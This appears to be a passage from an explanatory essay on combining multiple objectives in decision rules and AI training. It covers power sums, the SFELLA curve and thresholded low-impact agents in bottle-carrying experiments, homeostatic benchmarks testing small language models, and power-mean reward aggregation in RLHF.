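On repeated trips, the robot can alternate between P and R instead of tossing a coin. The *Survey* credits White (1982) with showing that alternation can beat a fixed compromise even if later results count for less. Suppose each trip counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the robot starts with P. Its total risk is 10/(1 − γ²), compared with 6/(1 − γ) for always taking Q, and its total time is lower than its total risk. Alternating therefore beats Q on both time and risk if γ is above two thirds. Below that, the later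 safe trips count for too little to offset the risk of the first trip.

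## Learning agents that penalise large losses more than proportionally

A robot that adds up losses can still take the compromise route Q if its designer has it square each loss first. At equal weights, P and R then each total ½ × 100 = 50, while Q totals ½ × 36 + ½ × 36 = 36. Squaring penalises large losses more than proportionally, since a loss twice as large counts four times as much. Rules of this kind apply a nonlinear function to each gain or loss and then add up the results, so they fall between the plain sum and the worst-violation rule.

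### Power sums

The simplest curves are powers. A power sum raises each loss to an exponent p before adding:

cost(w) = the sum of l_i^p over the desires i that w violates

For the three flats, with losses of 5, 3, 3 and 2, the choice depends on p:

| Exponent | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | A, B, C |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 13.2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 25 | 18 | 22 | B, C, A |
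| 10 | 9,765,625 | 118,098 | 119,122 | B, C, A |

A and B tie when 5^p = 2 × 3^p. Dividing by 3^p gives (5/3)^p = 2, so p = ln 2 / ln(5/3), or about 1.36. The robot switches to Q at the same exponent, because 10/6 equals 5/3.

Flat A also falls behind C once p passes about 1.78. The loss for noise, raised to the power p, then exceeds the other three combined, so the totals rank all sixteen worlds as leximin does. As p grows, the p-th root of each total approaches the largest single loss. At p = 10, the roots are 5 for A, 3.215 for B and 3.218 for C. The gap between B and C keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the parking space still affects the ranking and the drowning effect does not occur.

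If every desire is either fulfilled or violated, changing the desires' strengths can do anything an exponent can. Squaring the flat-hunter's losses, for example, is the same as using the additive rule with strengths of 25, 9, 9 and 4. When losses come in degrees, an exponent can lead to choices that new weights can't reproduce. In the robot's case, no weights on delay and risk make a plain sum select Q.

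### A curve for gains and losses

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In the multi-objective form, it keeps a separate estimate for each objective and needs a rule for combining them. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* gives the example of an agent that must both make money and avoid harming its environment.

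Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed several curves for such agents. They wanted an agent that gives priority to its worst-served objective without ignoring the others. Their main proposal, "split-function exp-log loss aversion" or SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently:

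f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Here x is the value of an action for one objective. The agent adds up f(x) over all objectives and chooses the action with the highest total. Near zero, gains and losses count almost equally. Farther from zero, each extra gain adds less to the total, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size.

They compared this curve with three others. ELA uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well, so no gain can ever be worth more than 1. LELA adds x to that formula, so large gains keep nearly their full value. SEBA leaves the main objective as it is and squares the losses on objectives that concern safety. The curves differ greatly in how large a gain on one objective has to be to make up for a loss on another:

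| Rule | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SEBA | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 | about 194 million |
| ELA | impossible | impossible | impossible |

SFELLA therefore allows compensation in principle but almost rules it out for losses of 3 or more. Under ELA, no single gain can make up for a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69).

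The comparison also included a thresholded method from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021). A low-impact agent tries to do its main task without unnecessary side effects, such as a mobile robot knocking things over. With this method, the agent first compares actions by their side effects, treating all actions within a set limit as equal, then uses the main task to break ties. The flat-hunter's maximum noise level works the same way.

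### Carrying bottles

The best test of the difference between these rules is a task in which an agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five tiles, from a supply at one end to a delivery point at the other. The agent gains 25 for each delivery and loses 1 for each step. It can carry both bottles at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three tiles in between. A dropped bottle breaks and incurs a penalty of 1 on the agent's second objective.

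The researchers judged the agent by a score it never saw, which was the main reward minus 50 for every bottle left on the ground. The agent's own penalty for a breakage was therefore far too small, as can easily happen when a designer underestimates a side effect.

If the agent starts at the supply, carrying the bottles one at a time takes 14 steps, which gives a main reward of 50 − 14 = 36. Carrying both together takes 6 steps, but the chance of a breakage is 1 − 0.9³, about 27%, and fetching a replacement takes 9 more steps. The average main reward is therefore 50 − 6 − 0.27 × 9 = 41.6.

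| Plan | Main reward | Breakage penalty | Plain sum | SFELLA total | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both at once | 41.6 | −0.27 | 41.3 | 3.44 | 28 |
| one at a time | 36 | 0 | 36 | 3.61 | 36 |

The agent that uses a plain sum carries both bottles and accepts the breakages. The SFELLA agent carries one at a time, and so does the thresholded agent if its limit is tight enough. These calculated averages agree well with the experiment, in which the trained agents' final scores were 27.4 for the plain sum and 36.0 for the other two.

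SFELLA's agent is cautious in this task mainly because SFELLA compresses gains. The logarithm reduces the advantage of carrying both bottles from 5.6 points to 0.14, which is less than the breakage penalty even without the exponential curve. LELA has the same exponential term but leaves large gains almost unchanged, so by the same calculation its agent would carry both bottles. SEBA's agent also carries both, because squaring a loss of 0.27 makes it smaller.

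### Final scores and learning speed

The other three tasks are similarly small. In one, a dropped bottle doesn't break and the agent can pick it up again. In another, the agent can take a shortcut through doors, which it should close behind it. In the last, called Sokoban after a puzzle game, a box blocks the way, and the quickest solution is to push it into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it.

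Each agent trained for 5,000 attempts and then made 100 more without learning, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The figures come from a fuller 2023 version of the study. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Sum, final | SFELLA, final | Thresholded, final | Sum, while learning | SFELLA, while learning | Thresholded, while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
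| unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

SFELLA's advantage over the thresholded method is that it learns faster, most clearly in the task with breakable bottles. In some repetitions, the thresholded agent's main reward stopped improving around attempt 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until around attempt 4,000. While exploring, the thresholded agent sometimes picked up two bottles. Any move towards the delivery point then risked a breakage beyond its limit, and it couldn't put a bottle down, so it stayed where it was. A SFELLA agent in the same position still gives some weight to finishing the task.

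To test this explanation, the researchers rounded the values to increasingly coarse steps before applying the curve. This made SFELLA less sensitive to small changes, as a threshold is. Its performance generally fell, and with breakable bottles it lost its lead.

SFELLA clearly fails in Sokoban. The researchers suggest that it may be especially important there to get the side effects right before pursuing the main reward, as the thresholded method does.

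Another experiment shows why the curve for gains should not level off completely. An agent moved between tiles that supplied food, drink or gold. Food and drink ran down over time, but gold didn't. When a gold tile yielded 16 times its original amount, an agent with a curve equivalent to ELA spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, while a SFELLA agent spent 258. The SFELLA agent ended up with slightly less food and drink but far more gold. In a simpler version without gold, an agent using a plain sum settled on one resource and neglected the other.

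### When the units change

The researchers also multiplied either the main reward or the side-effect penalty by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. With breakable bottles, SFELLA's final score stayed at 36.0 however they scaled the main reward. Multiplying a large reward by 100 adds about 4.6 (ln 100) to its logarithm under both plans, so the difference between the plans hardly changes. The plain sum's final score varied from 36.0 with the smallest main reward to 16.3 with the largest.

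Changing the penalty hurt performance more. At a tenth of the original penalty, SFELLA's final score fell to 16.0 and the thresholded agent's to 27.6. At a hundredth, they fell to 7.0 and 17.3. With a penalty 100 times as large, both agents had a final score of 36.0, but SFELLA averaged −3.5 while learning, compared with 6.1 for the plain sum.

The researchers expected SFELLA to have its greatest advantage when the scales changed, but concluded that the support for this was mixed. When they rescaled the main reward, SFELLA learned significantly better than the thresholded method in 10 of 16 comparisons and worse in 5. When they rescaled the penalty, it did better in 6 and worse in 2.

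The choice of unit can change which option is better, even when every objective uses the same unit. Suppose the flat-hunter replaces each loss l with e^l − 1, as SFELLA does. With the original strengths, A's total loss is 147 and B's is 38, so B is better. If the flat-hunter divides every strength by ten, giving 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, A's total is 0.65 and B's is 0.70, so A is better, although the relative importance of the desires hasn't changed. Power sums avoid this particular problem because multiplying every loss by ten multiplies every total by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

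Smith and colleagues address this with a scaling factor for each objective, which a person could set or the agent could learn, but they left all the factors at 1 in their experiments. They designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, although the rewards in their tasks varied much more widely. They later suggested scaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. This would make the curve behave more predictably, but it would also tie an objective's importance to how much it varies. The agent would treat a trivial side effect and a disastrous one as equally serious if each usually stayed close to its own average size.

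### Where zero lies

With most curves, the agent's choice also depends on the point that separates gains from losses. With squared costs, the robot takes Q. If ten minutes of loading is added to every route, the unweighted totals become 200 for P, 292 for Q and 400 for R, so the robot takes P instead. The weighted maximum had the same weakness, but the plain sum did not.

Smith and colleagues set zero at the value of doing nothing and require their curves to keep gains positive and losses negative. For some objectives they can identify a more natural zero, such as no harm done or a temperature exactly on target. SEBA needs a zero only for these objectives, because it keeps the main reward linear. This works well when the safety objectives have a best possible level, but it loses the flattening of gains that kept the bottles intact under SFELLA.

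### Caution and inaction

An agent that compares every action with doing nothing may end up doing nothing. Suppose an action brings a gain of 3 on one objective and a loss of 1 on another. The plain sum is 2, so an additive agent acts. SFELLA converts the gain to 1.39 and the loss to −1.72, which add up to −0.33, so an agent using it does nothing. With dozens of objectives, almost any action will be bad for at least one of them, and a curve that magnifies losses could lead the agent to reject every useful action.

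The researchers propose that the agent ask a human for guidance when it would choose an action under a plain sum but reject it under the curve, and it has no other usable plan. This is a sensible way to limit questions, but it requires a person who can answer in time. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which is false for a car stopped on a level crossing.

In another respect, these agents aren't cautious enough, because they apply the curve to average values. A 27% chance of a breakage therefore counts as a certain loss of 0.27. Applying the curve to each outcome before averaging would raise the penalty for carrying both bottles from 0.31 to 0.47. The difference is much larger for rare disasters. A 1% chance of a loss of 10 averages to a loss of 0.1, which gives the SFELLA agent a penalty of about 0.11. Applying the curve before averaging would give a penalty of about 220.

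Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates interfere with non-linear rules for choosing actions, a problem they say nobody had reported before. A rule with strict priorities is especially vulnerable, because a tiny error on the first objective can outweigh a large difference on the second.

### Objectives an agent can overfulfil

Under SFELLA, each further gain adds less utility than the last but always adds some. That doesn't suit objectives such as eating, where too much is harmful. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. A homeostatic objective has a target, and utility falls as the quantity moves above or below it, so the utility curve is shaped like an upside-down U.

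*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces a set of tests built around such objectives. An agent moves around a small grid for 400 steps and loses points if it eats or drinks too little or too much. In the hardest single-agent version, it must also collect both gold and silver, with optional diminishing returns. Pihlakas compared random moves, three standard learning algorithms in three configurations each, the small language model GPT-4o mini, and a program with handwritten rules. The average scores below are for layouts that changed between training and testing.

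| Task | Random moves | Learning algorithms | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food without an upper limit | 0.9 | 0.5 to 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| food with an upper limit | −90.8 | −92.4 to −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| food and drink with upper limits | −181.8 | −184.6 to −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| food, drink, gold and silver | −176.5 | −183.4 to −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |

The handwritten rules show that the tasks are manageable. Several learning agents did very well when more food was always better, but about as badly as an agent moving at random when there was an upper limit. The language model's scores are weaker evidence than the learning algorithms' scores because they come from a single trial per task, while the learning algorithms had 100 trials.

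In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only a few numbers to control. In one task, the models had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 for 100 steps, while random changes pushed each quantity up or down. A model gained 1 point for every unit it consumed. At each step when a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the full deviation. The models saw the points for each objective separately, without a total.

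Both models largely succeeded with one such quantity. With two, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one while the other stayed close to its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of the second quantity in steps of five, eventually taking 325 units at once. It earned 325 points for that consumption and lost about 110,000, because the quantity was by then almost 11,000 above its target.

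Another task had diminishing returns. At each step, the models divided ten units between two stocks, and the reward from each stock grew with the logarithm of its size. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first stock. The last ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the other stock. An explicit hint about the need for balance improved results but did not prevent such failures.

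Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible explanations: the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on maximising, or have learned during training to add up rewards linearly. Under a linear sum, the best choice is often to put everything into one objective. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models with curved utility functions so that balance becomes the better strategy.

But linear addition can't fully explain this behaviour. A model that simply added up the points it saw would have stopped consuming long before the penalty reached 110,000, since each extra unit subtracted far more points than it added. In the second task, the reward already included the logarithm, so adding the points would have favoured balance. A bad aggregation rule might have taught the models a habit of pursuing one objective, but in these runs they failed to follow any plausible rule. *BioBlue*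 tested two small models from 2024 and reports no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often such runs happen or whether newer models have the same problem.

### Training language models with other averages

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. If they use separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they again need a rule for combining the rewards.

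According to *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), the usual way to combine rewards is a simple weighted average. One objection is that this gives the same credit for improving a quality that is already satisfactory as for improving one that is far too low. The paper proposes the Inada Reward Transformation, which curves each reward before combining them. It is named after conditions in economics under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and further units are worth less and less.

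A power mean offers a whole range of such rules. For positive rewards r_i and weights w_i that add up to 1, it is

M_p = (sum of w_i × r_i^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted rewards is the square root of their product. As p falls without limit, it approaches the smallest reward. For losses, a larger exponent makes the rule more cautious, but for gains a smaller one does. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while another scores 0.6 and 0.5:

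| Answer | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Smallest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The ordinary average favours the first answer, and the other three rules favour the second.

Training directly on such a rule takes a lot of compute, because developers have to retrain the model whenever they change the exponent or the weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) replaces the problem with a series of smaller ones, each of which uses only an ordinary weighted sum. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a version that needs almost no new training, because it combines models already trained for the separate objectives. They also describe how to prepare a small collection of models so that, for each of many rules, at least one model performs nearly as well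 as possible. Developers could then compare the trade-offs before choosing an exponent.

The problem of the zero level remains, and it may be worse here than in the bottle task. A standard reward model learns only the differences between scores from comparisons, so adding 1 to all its scores changes none of its predictions about which answer people prefer. But adding 1 to all the scores from both reward models in the example changes the geometric means to 1.57 and 1.55, and the first answer wins again. Anyone who trains with a power mean therefore has to justify the choice of zero as well as the exponent.

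### Several objectives and several people

The same formulas can combine the preferences of different people, and some methods combine both objectives and people's preferences. Shapira and colleagues extend their approach to groups that give the objectives different weights. One group may care more about safety and another about helpfulness, so the method needs a value for each group and then a rule for combining the groups. *APPA* (2026) concentrates on how to combine the groups. It replaces the single reward used in training with a combination of different groups' rewards that adapts during training, and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

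Within one agent, a curve can be justified on the grounds that a very unsafe answer is bad however helpful it is. Between groups, the justification can be fairness, since a curve can give priority to the people the model serves worst. Someone could accept either justification and reject the other, so developers shouldn't assume that one exponent suits both.

When preferences belong to different people, a system can also avoid combining them into one ranking. Shapira and colleagues describe training a set of reward functions that reproduces the disagreement. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, 70% of the reward functions should prefer it too. A system could then offer both answers, or vary its answers in proportion to people's views. This makes sense when different users can receive different answers. The flat-hunter can live in only one flat, and knowing that 70% of the desires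 on the list favour a particular flat would not settle which one to take.
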